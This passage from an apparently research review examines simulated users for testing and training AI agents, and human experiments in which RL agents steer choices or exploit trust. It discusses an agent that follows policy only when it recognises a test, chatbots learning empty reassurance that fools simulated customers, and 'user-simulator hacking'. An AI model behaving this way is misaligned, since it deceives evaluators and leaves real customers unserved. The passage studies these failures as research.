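To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things the agent can't have changed, such as their race or whether they had already heard of a book. They call these negative controls. Each question goes to a separate copy of the conversation, so it can't affect the other answers. They measure drift as half the sum of the absolute differences between the answers' probabilities under the two agents, the same distance used for the model error e.

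In one of their tests, simulated users discussed a book or film with an assistant, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. The assistant had instructions to be positive in one condition and negative in the other. For most of the language models playing the users, answers to the negative controls differed substantially between the conditions. For a yes-or-no attribute that splits evenly, however, chance alone would produce an average distance between conditions of about 0.10 with the 30 trials per persona that most models had, and about 0.25 with the five trials for Gemini 3 Flash.

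With films, the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted. Lin and colleagues suggest that such models are worse at inferring unstated details. If so, better models could drift more. But one of the two, Gemma 3 4B, drifted more than any other model in a separate survey test, so size and age can't fully explain the drift. In that test, the simulated users read a leading political statement, and some of the negative controls were other political questions. The statement might also change real people's answers to those questions, so part of the measured drift may be realistic.

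To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users in both conditions for further details, pick one set of answers at random, and add it to the persona for both agents. Repeating this reduced drift for many models, though not all. Adding details such as income and education sometimes increased drift, while asking questions closely related to the task usually reduced it. The estimated effect of the assistant's attitude changed over the first few repetitions and then settled, but without ratings from real people, nobody can tell whether it settled on the right value.

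Adding details may work less well for simulated people who have no preference. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) found that their choices can still drift even when the persona says they are indifferent, and that incidental features of how the options are presented can affect those choices. This can happen even when the simulated person reports the right attitude if asked. A simulated customer who doesn't care whether a refund comes as cash or credit may lean towards whichever option an agent presents more attractively, and the tester may mistake this for a difference in the agents' quality.

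### Agents that recognise a simulated person

The tested agent may also behave differently in a simulation, if it can tell that its user is artificial. Suppose an agent follows the refund policy whenever it takes the user for a simulation and breaks it otherwise. If it recognises a share s of simulated users and mistakes a share r of real users for simulated ones, then:

failure rate in use − failure rate in the test = (1 − r) − (1 − s) = s − r

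If an agent could spot the default simulated customer as well as the judges in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* did, s would be 53.5% and r would be 20.0%. Its failure rate could then be 33.5 points higher with real customers than in the test. The gap would disappear with the searched personas, which the judges rated as human about as often as they did real people.

A simulation can match people's writing style more closely than another and still be easier to tell from real people. In *MIMESIS*, Claude Opus 5 scored 3.92 out of 5 for similarity to people's writing style, compared with 3.70 for a small model trained to simulate users. Yet a judge found the small model harder to tell from people, although the judge still succeeded far more often than chance.

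A judge's success proves only that there are signs the user is simulated. The judge is looking for them, while a customer-service agent has other work to do and might treat the user the same way even if it noticed. Noticing could make the agent either more careful in the test than with customers or, if it believes nothing is real, more careless.

A tester can check for such an effect by giving the agent pairs of messages that make the same request, one from a real customer and one from a simulated customer, and comparing how it handles the refund. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, removes the clues in the user's messages, but an implausible order history or a shop with only a few products could still reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

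## Designs made on fitted models and then tried on real people

Several teams have optimised a system entirely on fitted models of people and then tested it on new people. In the best-known cases, the system worked. These systems are much simpler than a customer-service agent. They hand out rewards or divide money, and people respond by pressing a button or moving a slider.

### Steering choices with rewards

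Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an agent to steer people towards one of two options. In each of 100 rounds, a person chose the left or the right square and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it couldn't reward only the target square. A person choosing at random would pick the target 50% of the time.

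The researchers fitted a small recurrent network to the choices of 484 people who had played the game without a steering agent. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train the agent on it, rewarding the agent each time the simulated player chose the target. The agent received the network's summary of the game so far. When real people played instead, the network kept updating its summary from what each person did, and the agent used the summary to place the next rewards.

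Simulated players chose the target 76.4% of the time, and 157 new people chose it 70% of the time. About three-quarters of the simulated effect carried over. The simulation overestimated the effect but correctly predicted that the agent could steer people.

Some of that excess probably comes from how the researchers selected the agent. They trained it with 18 combinations of settings, scored each at nine stages of training, and kept the version that steered the simulated players best. Each score came from 2,000 simulated games, so luck can't have affected the choice much, though a quirk of the network could have. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new people may also have differed from those whose data the model was fitted to.

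In simulated games, the agent typically began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player was choosing the target regularly, the agent used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to find them. It also began to reward the target only some of the time, which saved rewards without much effect on the player's choices. One simulated player tended to go back to the target after trying the other square and finding nothing, so the agent placed a reward on the other square just after each of these attempts, when the player had probably left.

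These tactics depend on the player's habits. To show this, the researchers repeated the procedure with Q-learners, programs that estimate each option's reward and update that estimate after every result. They fitted a second network to 1,000 Q-learners and trained a second agent on it.

| Network used to train the agent | Players the agent then met | Share of choices on the target |
|---|---|---|
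| Fitted to Q-learners | The same network | 73.8% |
| Fitted to Q-learners | Real Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Fitted to Q-learners | The network fitted to people | 58.1% |
| Fitted to people | The same network | 76.4% |
| Fitted to people | New people | 70% |
| Fitted to people | The network fitted to Q-learners | 55.2% |

With Q-learners, the agent lost only 0.4 points when it moved from the network to the learners themselves. The method therefore transfers almost perfectly when the players follow a simple rule and all come from the same population, and the larger loss with people must have other causes. The table also shows that an agent does much worse when it is designed on a model of the wrong kind of learner. However, the 58.1% comes from a simulation, since nobody tried the Q-learning agent on people.

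### Trust and attention

The same team applied their method to a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor receives 20 units and sends some to a trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. The researchers fitted a network to data from 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. They then trained two agents on this network, one to earn as much as possible and the other to finish with the same total as the investor.

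Both agents achieved their aims with new people. The selfish agent earned more than the fair agent or the random trustee, and the fair agent left the smallest gap between the players' earnings. Both did slightly worse than in simulation. The selfish agent repaid generously at first to gain the investor's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

The network's training data almost certainly did not include this full plan, because a random trustee has only about a one in ten million chance of producing any particular sequence of ten repayments. The data did include people's responses to parts of the plan, such as a high repayment in round two or a low one in round seven. For this game, that was enough for the network to predict roughly how people would respond to the whole plan.

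In a third task, people saw 350 shapes, a tenth of which were of a rare kind. They had to press a key for the common kind and hold back for the rare kind. The agent chose the order of the shapes without seeing how the person responded, and tried to cause as many mistakes as possible. People made 11.7 errors on average with the agent's order and 9.5 with a random order. The researchers left out anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result is weak evidence about people who found the task very hard.

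Dezfouli and colleagues warn of extrapolation error, which in reinforcement learning means poor predictions in situations the data didn't cover. They used small networks to limit it, and suggest that others could record people playing with the new agent, refit the network and repeat. Using small networks is sensible, but they didn't compare how well agents trained on small and large networks transferred to people. For each network, they considered only 3, 5, 8 and 10 units and chose the size that best predicted held-out choices. The paper's supplement shows that the largest size, 10 units, did best for human choices between the squares.

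*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) analysed steering in the same two kinds of task, choices between two options and the test of attention, using networks of only four units. Networks of that size performed best in all 25 cross-validation runs. They are also much easier to inspect. Researchers can see whether the next result will strengthen or weaken any current preference, and therefore where that preference will settle.

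After an unrewarded choice of one option, players' preference settled at log-odds of −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under steering. If these figures refer to choosing that option again, the probabilities are 44% and 75%, so players under steering kept favouring an option that had just gone unrewarded.

This finding could mean that steering changes how people respond to a given history. If so, a network fitted to ordinary play must mispredict steered players, though evidently not badly enough to stop Dezfouli and colleagues' agent from working. The finding could also be a product of the network's small size. A steered player has usually had a run of rewards before a failure, and it makes sense to tolerate one failure after such a run. Four numbers may be too few to represent that history, which would make an unchanged habit look like a new one. Researchers could distinguish these explanations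 by checking how well a network fitted only to ordinary play predicts steered people's choices.

George and colleagues also found that 36% of people resisted steering, and that where a person's ordinary play settled predicted their susceptibility to it (correlation −0.60). An average of 70% can therefore come from a mix of people who hardly respond and people who respond very strongly.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

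The game with two squares comes from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein set up in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to compare mathematical models with psychological intuition. Entrants had to make people favour one of two options across 100 choices, again with exactly 25 rewards on each option. In the static track they submitted a fixed schedule of rewards, and in the dynamic track a program that could react to each person's choices.

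There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules. Nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of them on people, but a designer with a model can search them by computer. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the benefits and dangers of this approach by steering a simulated Q-learner. They built schedules with the correct model and with a wrong one, CATIE, which combines four tendencies: contingent averages, trends, inertia and exploration.

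| Schedule | Share of choices on the target |
|---|---|
| Intuition: target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% |
| Static, designed for a Q-learner | 64% |
| Static, designed for CATIE | 53% |
| Dynamic, designed for a Q-learner | 70% |
| Dynamic, designed for CATIE | 52% |

Schedules designed with the wrong model did worse than schedules based on simple intuition. Letting a schedule react to the player added six points with the right model and nothing with the wrong one.

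When the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people online, a schedule based on CATIE won the static track. According to the Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), it did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that designing with models was the most successful way to shape behaviour in this task.

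The results from the dynamic track make that conclusion harder to accept. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry that had no fitted model and did better than every other entry in either track. People chose its target 69.8% of the time. The paper's comparisons imply a rate of about 64% for the best static schedule.

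Their program relied on the idea that people like patterns. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before shortening the gaps again. If the player tried the other option, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. The program mostly placed the other option's rewards in rounds when the player expected a reward from the target, or left them until the end. People earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than by choosing at random.

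The idea came from a few informal trials with real people. In *Behind RaCaS*, an essay about the entry, the designers recall that colleagues who tried their early schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. Models based only on rewards leave out this habit of trying to work out the logic.

A program that reacts to each player has an advantage over a fixed schedule, so the result doesn't show that intuition is better than modelling. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations with a Q-learner, this advantage was six points, about the same as the program's lead over the CATIE schedule. Dezfouli and colleagues' agent is a closer comparison, since it also reacted to the player and had the same limits on rewards. Its 70% is almost the same as the handmade program's 69.8%. If people's results varied as much in both experiments, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points either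 way.

Even in the static track, modelling had only a small advantage over the best intuitive entry. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the same designers' best fixed schedule, which they also based on intuition, reached about 64% and didn't differ significantly from the winner. This fits the Hebrew University's statement if the university compared CATIE with the intuitive schedules as a group. An organisation that needed a working design could have used either method, but to use intuition it would have needed to know which intuition to trust.

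Dan and Loewenstein also proposed using such contests to compare models. They would use each model to design something, try the designs on people, and rank the models by the results. Researchers usually rank models by how well they predict recorded choices, which requires a way to penalise complicated models and covers only the recorded conditions. Ranking models by contest is attractive for testing agents because it measures whether an agent that does well with the model also does well with people, which is what a developer needs to know.

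However, the ranking also depends on the designer. There are so many possible schedules that a good model could lose because its designer used a poor search program. A successful design also confirms only the predictions it relied on. A design that exploits a habit the model has but people don't will fail and expose the error. But if the model lacks a habit that people do have, such as a liking for patterns, the design may still work and the omission will go unnoticed.

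### Sharing rules that win votes

In the investment game described earlier, Koster and colleagues trained an agent to design a rule for dividing the common fund among imitation networks, which contributed and voted in place of people. In most versions of the game, one player received ten coins a round and the other three received fewer. The agent's rule paid people mainly according to the share of their own coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs.

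After playing under both, new groups of people preferred the agent's rule to each of its rivals:

| Rival rule | Votes for the agent's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back their own contribution times 1.6 | 60.8% |
| Payment by share of own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Divided by trained human referees | 63.3% |
| Designed by an agent trained on "rational" simulated players | 57.2% |

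The imitation networks had also predicted which rival would be hardest to beat. Before the human vote, Koster and colleagues ran a tournament among simulated players that covered the first three rivals and many mixtures of them. The winning rule paid players according to the share of their own coins they contributed. When real people voted, it was also the strongest of the three against the agent's rule.

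The last row of the table is some of the best evidence that a model's realism matters, because the two agents differed only in the simulated people they trained on. The "rational" players knew the sharing rule exactly and adjusted their contributions to increase their own payoff. Those contributions were not based on human data, but the rational players and the imitation networks voted by the same formula, which the researchers had based on human votes.

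When players had unequal amounts, the agent trained on rational players learned to pay mostly the three poorer ones, who had a majority of the votes. With real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone became worse off. When all four players received ten coins, real voters had no clear preference between the two agents' rules, with 47.9% for those of the agent trained on imitation networks. The less realistic model, that of rational players, was good enough in that case, so a developer who tested only equal groups would have concluded that human data was unnecessary.

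The imitation networks were fitted to data from more than 4,000 people who had played under various sharing rules, including earlier versions of the agent's own. The vote is therefore good evidence that repeated rounds of fitting, training and testing with people work, but weaker evidence that a model will work the first time a developer trains an agent on it.

### A shared pool that can run out

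*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind study, used a game in which mistakes could have permanent effects. Four players share a pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager divides units from the pool among the players, who keep what they want and return the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool can't exceed 200 units and can't recover from zero. It lasts indefinitely if players keep 29% of what they receive, but each player earns more in the short run by keeping everything.

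The researchers fitted recurrent networks to human play and trained an agent as the manager, with the players' total earnings as its reward. They then compared the agent with three fixed rules, using 40 new groups of people for each. The proportional rule divided the pool according to what each player had returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule was halfway between that and equal shares.

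| Manager | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Trained agent | 65% | about 36% |

Under the proportional rule, a player who once returned nothing never received anything again. The agent usually gave such players nothing for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

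Simulated and real games had very similar distributions of earnings, inequality, active players and the round in which the pool ran out. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues went too far in concluding from this that the model could in theory evaluate any new rule. They judged the match mainly by overlaying plots, and the first networks had already been fitted to data covering much of the same range of play. An earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), reports that the fitted data came from 537 games, including 234 with a prototype of the agent and many with random mixtures of equal and proportional sharing.

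A better test came when the researchers wrote a simple rule of their own that imitated the agent. If R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round and C is what all four returned, player i receives:

w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/C,  where w = (R/200)²²

When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone receives 50 units. At 180 units, w is about 0.1, so a player who returned nothing gets about 4 units. At 100 units, that player gets almost nothing. The researchers chose the exponent 22 by trying about a hundred values on the simulated players, which had not previously been exposed to a rule of this kind.

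The simulation predicted that the simple rule would do about as well as the agent, and with new groups of people the two didn't differ significantly in total earnings. Both beat the proportional rule, and the simple rule left players more equal than the agent did. The simulation therefore succeeded in predicting behaviour under a new rule, but the change was modest, because the networks had been trained on many fixed mixtures of equal and proportional sharing and the simple rule only moved between such mixtures during a game. A comparison with forty groups per rule could also have failed to detect a small difference in earnings.

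The researchers then refitted the networks to 990 games, including those with the simple rule, and trained a new agent. People earned more with this agent than with the simple rule, though their earnings were again less equal. But they rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again.

The simulation could not have predicted this, because the simulated players only decided how much to return and the agent's only goal was total earnings. Even the voting formula from the investment game would have missed part of it, since it depended on payments and not on whether people understood the rule. A company that optimised an agent on simulated purchases could likewise release one that increases sales but that customers would rather not deal with again.

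The preference may be partly due to the instructions. People playing under the simple rule read that the manager would share widely when the pool was full and favour those who returned the most when it was low. People playing with the agent were told only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A fairer comparison would give both groups an equally clear explanation, though the agent's policy is hard to explain.

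### Possible reasons for the successes

These tasks were mostly short, people had few options, and the researchers had plenty of data from varied conditions. The networks were mostly small.

| Task | Rounds | Options the network chose between | Data used for fitting | Recurrent units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 100 | 2 | 484 people | 10 |
| Holding back for rare shapes | 350 | 2 | 770 people | 8 |
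| Trust game | 10 | 5 | 232 people | 3 |
| Investment game | 10 | up to 11 | over 4,000 people | 16 |
| Shared pool, first networks | 40 | 10 | 537 games of four | 64 |
| Shared pool, later networks | 40 | 10 | 990 games of four | 512 |

Small networks can't be essential, because the agent trained on 512-unit networks also worked with people. The shared-pool team noticed that larger networks and longer training usually improved their results. But the 512-unit networks had been fitted to games with both a similar agent and the rival rule, so they didn't have to extrapolate much. A small network may still be safer when an agent is likely to behave in ways the data don't cover, which is why Dezfouli and colleagues used one.

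Short games probably helped, but they can't be the whole explanation either. The task with 350 shapes was long, though each response depended little on earlier ones. In the shared-pool game, one bad round could affect all the later ones, but the simulation was still accurate over 40 rounds. It also predicted that the agent's games would last 271 rounds on average if allowed to continue, but nobody has checked this with people.

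In every task in these studies, the network only had to choose among a few buttons or ranges of amounts. None of the studies tested whether this mattered by comparing it with a version in which people could write whatever they liked. The successes are therefore weak evidence about agents that hold conversations.

The evidence is stronger for varied data. In the trust game, the trustee's repayments were random, which avoided the selection effects that can distort records of people playing each other. The shared-pool team also varied the rules at random from game to game. The comparison with rational players is more direct evidence for the value of human data, at least when players start with unequal amounts. But no team fitted one network to varied play and another to the same amount of uniform play, then tested both resulting agents on people to compare them.

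Most of these agents could also adjust when a real person chose the wrong square or returned too little, so a wrong prediction in one round didn't have to ruin the next. A fixed schedule can't do this. The dynamic schedule designed for the wrong model shows that feedback isn't enough by itself, but it may allow an agent to succeed with a model that is only roughly right.

People also had little time or reason to resist the agents. In the shared-pool study, some groups played three games in a row with the later agent, whose goal was to increase their earnings, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third. People who faced the selfish trustee played only ten rounds with it and had no second game in which to use what they had learned.

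## Agents that overfit to simulated people

An agent overfits to simulated people when training improves its score with them but not with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues' steering agent kept about three-quarters of its effect when it moved from simulated players to real ones, but other agents have kept much less.

### How training finds a model's errors

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot about a missing refund. The chatbot can sort out the refund, or it can do nothing and say the money is on its way. Real customers are satisfied 60% of the time if it sorts out the refund and 20% of the time if it only reassures them. A simulated customer reacts realistically when the chatbot sorts out the refund, but is satisfied with empty reassurance 90% of the time.

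Before training, the chatbot offers empty reassurance in 5% of conversations. It satisfies 61.5% of simulated customers and 58% of real ones, so a tester who compared the two rates would think the simulation was excellent. But RL training shifts the chatbot towards whatever earns the most reward, which here is empty reassurance. By the end it does nothing else, and it satisfies 90% of simulated customers and 20% of real ones. The simulated customer hasn't changed, but training has moved the chatbot from behaviour that the simulation judged accurately to behaviour whose success it overestimates.

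A simulated customer who is merely too easy to please does much less damage. Suppose both approaches work 20 points more often with simulated customers than with people:

| Simulated customer | Before training: simulated | Before training: people | After training: simulated | After training: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts empty reassurance | 61.5% | 58% | 90% | 20% |
| Too easy to please in every way | 78% | 58% | 80% | 60% |

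The easy customer gives a worse forecast before training, but sorting out the refund still scores higher than reassurance, so the chatbot learns the right behaviour. To tell the two problems apart, a tester has to compare how much the agent gained from training with simulated people and with real ones, because its scores reflect both problems.

Errors that make the agent's score too low are harder to notice. The agent learns to avoid the situations where they occur, so it may never discover an approach that real people would have liked.

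The simulation lemma can't rule out overfitting, because its bound holds only for the conversations one agent has, and training changes those conversations. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a version of the lemma that gives the most weight to early errors. In a ten-turn conversation, an error in the first turn counts ten times as much as one in the last.

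### Cooks and their clones

Researchers ran into this problem in games before it mattered for chatbots. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, serve it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, so neither player gains from the other's mistakes.

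Carroll and colleagues trained one agent with copies of itself and another with a population of similar agents, using no human data for either. They trained a third with a clone of a human player. For each of five kitchen layouts, they had about 16 recorded games between two people. They split these games at random into two halves and used behaviour cloning to fit a network to each half. They trained the third agent with one of these clones and kept the other for testing.

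The agents without human data played very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the held-out clone. In one kitchen, an agent trained with copies of itself used only one of the two pots. People used both, so the agent would wait for soup from the pot it always used while its partner filled the other. A copy of the agent is an extreme case of an unrealistic simulated player, because it always behaves like the partner the agent trained with.

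The agent trained with the human clone did much better with the held-out clone. It still did worse than an agent trained directly with the held-out clone, which shows that some of what the first agent had learned applied only to its own training partner.

A planning algorithm, which computes nearly perfect moves for a given partner, was more fragile. It did well when it played with the clone it had planned for. When it planned for the training clone but played with the held-out one, the pair got stuck in loops, although both clones came from the same set of games. The researchers had made the clones' moves completely predictable in this test to keep the calculations manageable. That may have made the plans more fragile, but planning and RL also differ in other ways.

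Then 60 people, recruited online, each played all five layouts with one of the three RL agents. The agent trained with the human clone earned significantly more points overall than the other two. It did better in three layouts and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than with the held-out clone. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people learn. When an agent kept to one route to the counter, people noticed and got out of its way, which helped the least flexible agents most. The clones did not learn, so they made those agents look worse than they were.

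A held-out clone can reveal quirks that the training clone picked up by chance from its half of the games, but not errors that both clones share. Both clones here learned from games that people played with each other, not with an AI. They had the same network design, used the same description of the kitchen, and had no memory. Both could get stuck repeating a useless action, such as walking into the other cook, until the researchers added a rule that made them move at random after three steps in one place. An agent that exploited any of these shared features would have looked just as good with the held-out clone.

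The clone moved more randomly than a self-trained agent, so its partner had to cope with more situations. That may be why training with a clone helped, whether or not the clone resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the agent trained with a population had the same weaknesses as the one trained with copies of itself, but they didn't rule it out.

### One assistant, several simulated users

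The most direct evidence about chatbots comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train several versions of one small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, as an assistant. The versions differed only in the simulated user they trained with. Two other language models graded each simulated conversation from 0 to 10, and the average grade was the reward.

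In the main experiment, all the simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was a role-player, which was given a description of what the user wanted and told to act like a human. A second role-player began with the opening message of a real conversation, and a third did the same with a random persona, such as an impatient user. The last was a fitted simulator, which the researchers trained to write the users' side of about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024.

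They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Participants chose a topic from a list. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, picked the better reply and continued the conversation from there. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% confidence interval |
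|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-player, against the starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against the starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with the simplest role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People detected no improvement in the assistant trained with the role-player. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator was better, though people still preferred the starting assistant's reply about four times in ten.

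Each conversation continued from the preferred reply, so both assistants often responded to a history that the other had partly written. The study therefore compares individual replies more than whole conversations, and it could miss a habit that does harm only when one assistant writes every reply in a conversation.

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with. One was a second fitted simulator, based on later conversations with different ChatGPT models. This table shows how far each assistant's grade rose above the starting assistant's, on a scale from 0 to 100:

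| Simulated user in training | Gain with that simulated user | Gain with the later fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 20.0 | 11.9 |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 23.5 | 13.6 |
| Role-player with real opening messages and personas | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 21.6 | 21.7 |

The role-players were also easier users than the later fitted simulator. The starting assistant, which had not trained with any role-player, scored 68.5 with the simplest one and 61.1 with the fitted simulator, a drop of 7.4 points. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player dropped 15.5 points, from 88.5 to 73.0. About half of that drop therefore came from the fitted simulator being a harder user, and the other half came from overfitting.

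When tested with another simulator, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player kept about 60% of its gain, but people noticed no gain. The two scales differ, so the results can't be compared exactly, but the simulator test probably understated the overfitting. One reason may be that the same two language models supplied the training reward and graded this test, so the assistant's score still included any gain from learning what those models rate highly.

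The fitted simulator's perfect result may also be inflated, because the later simulator shared its underlying model, fitting method and source of conversations, much as Carroll and colleagues' two clones did. In this case, however, the human study is evidence that a useful part of the gain was real.

### Larger role-players

Suh and colleagues tested whether using a stronger model would fix a role-player. They used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Three other language models grade that reply against a checklist.

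| Simulated user in training | Wins against the starting assistant |
|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas | 61.3% |
| The same, using the newer Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| The same, using Qwen3-32B | 63.3% |
| Fitted simulator, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% |
| Fitted simulator, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% |
| Fitted simulator, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% |

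Better prompts helped the role-player, but using newer and larger models for it made no significant difference. Among the fitted simulators, the largest trained a clearly better assistant than the smaller ones. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, whereas a larger fitted model captures more of what real users do. In the τ-bench comparison of 31 simulators, more capable models were also not reliably better at playing customers.

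WildBench favors the fitted simulators because its conversations come from the same collection as their training data. People tried only two of the assistants in the table, the one trained with the simplest role-player and the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter fitted simulator, so nobody knows whether they would also notice the benefit of personas or of a larger fitted model.

The effect also depends on the task. On WildBench, the choice between those two simulated users mattered most in creative writing. It made no significant difference in maths and coding, where success depends more on finding the right answer than on responding to the user. The human study covered only writing, so the effect it found is probably close to the largest.

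### A score that rises and then falls

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, call a similar problem "user-simulator hacking". They trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter agent on service tasks such as bookings and returns, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user. The user's temperature was 0.1 for one version, which made the user's replies very predictable, and 1 for the other. They tested both versions on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, first with DeepSeek as the user and then with GPT-4.1, but never with real people.

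The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training and learned faster than the one trained with the more varied user. Its test scores stayed high throughout when DeepSeek played the customer, but when GPT-4.1 did, its score on shopping tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The second agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first agent.

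The agent's scores with GPT-4.1 fell while its scores with DeepSeek held up. DeepSeek being more cooperative can't explain this, because that would make the GPT-4.1 scores lower from the start but wouldn't make them fall. Zeng and colleagues think the agent learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek. It may also have forgotten how to handle replies that the predictable DeepSeek never gave, and the scores fit both explanations.

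The main *LOGIGEN* result warrants some caution for the same reason. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%, with DeepSeek simulating the customer in both training and testing. Zeng and colleagues compare this with GPT-5's 80.0%, which comes from tests with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Their main agent trained at the higher temperature, but some of its gain may still depend on being tested with the same customer model it trained with.

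Training with a simulated user can improve an agent at one task and make it worse at another. Wang and colleagues trained a small model with a prompted language model as the user. Its accuracy in maths tutoring rose from 82.3% to 89.3%, but its score for document editing, which measures overlap with a target text, fell from 32.2 to 26.1. They report that prompted users often accept wrong answers or reveal the right one. An agent that learned to rely on being given the answer would do badly with a user who did not reveal the target text.

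When the researchers fitted the simulated user to recorded conversations, the scores rose to 91.5% and 34.6. They describe this simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but a larger language model played the user in those conversations, and no people took part in the test. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a mismatch between simulated users can hurt an agent, but gives little evidence of how either agent would do with people.

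### Realistic users and harder users

Two studies from October 2026 tried to give agents better simulated users to train with. *MIMESIS* introduces a simulated user of the same name, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on human conversations and on people's own accounts of why they wrote each message. The researchers, mostly at Meta, also trained it to show 13 awkward behaviours, such as leaving preferences unstated or not answering a request for clarification. They trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the simulator, and tested both with nine other simulated users.

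The agent trained with *MIMESIS* did better with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1. Turning the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes for the agent during training raised the average to 31.1. These comparisons don't show why the agent trained with GPT-5.5 did worse. It may have learned things that worked only on GPT-5.5, or it may have learned less.

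The main experiments with the trained agents involved no real people. Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators resemble each other more than they resemble people, so using nine simulated users is less reassuring than it sounds.

The study's other main comparison concerns whether simulated users are easier than people, not overfitting. On τ-bench, an agent based on GPT-5.5 with no extra training succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when leading commercial models played the customer. The paper reports a 63.6% success rate with people for this agent, exactly the rate Zhou and colleagues measured for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from their data, some of the gap exists because the newer agent is better, not because simulated customers are easier.

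*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only simulated users and made them harder to understand without changing their goals or knowledge. A language model played a cooperative customer, and a program replaced some of the customer's sentences with "[inaudible]" before the agent saw them.

Hiding about 40% of the sentences lowered every agent's success rate. For example, an agent trained with fully audible customers fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on τ²-bench's shopping tasks. That looks like overfitting until one checks the same model before training, which fell from 46.7% to 32.0%. The gains from training with audible customers were:

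| Task and model size | Gain with audible customers | Gain with 40% of sentences hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 4 billion parameters | 7.2 points | 9.2 points |
| Shopping, 2 billion parameters | −1.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Bookings, 4 billion parameters | 8.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Bookings, 2 billion parameters | 25.9 points | 23.0 points |

Three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points, so it is not clear that any gains were lost. The audible customers were easier, but the agents hadn't overfitted to them much, at least in this respect.

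If they had, training with partly inaudible customers should have helped. With standard RL, it didn't improve success with such customers by more than the normal variation between runs. It did with a different training method, which had the agent write down what the task required and what was still missing, and used these notes to compare similar moments in different conversations. With 40% of sentences hidden in both training and testing, this method raised the smaller model's success rate on bookings from 72.0% to 76.8%. It also helped agents that had trained only with audible customers, so part of the problem was how the agents learned rather than whom they practised with.

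Hidden sentences are a mild test of realism, because the agent can see from the marker that something is missing. Real customers who leave out a detail give no such warning.

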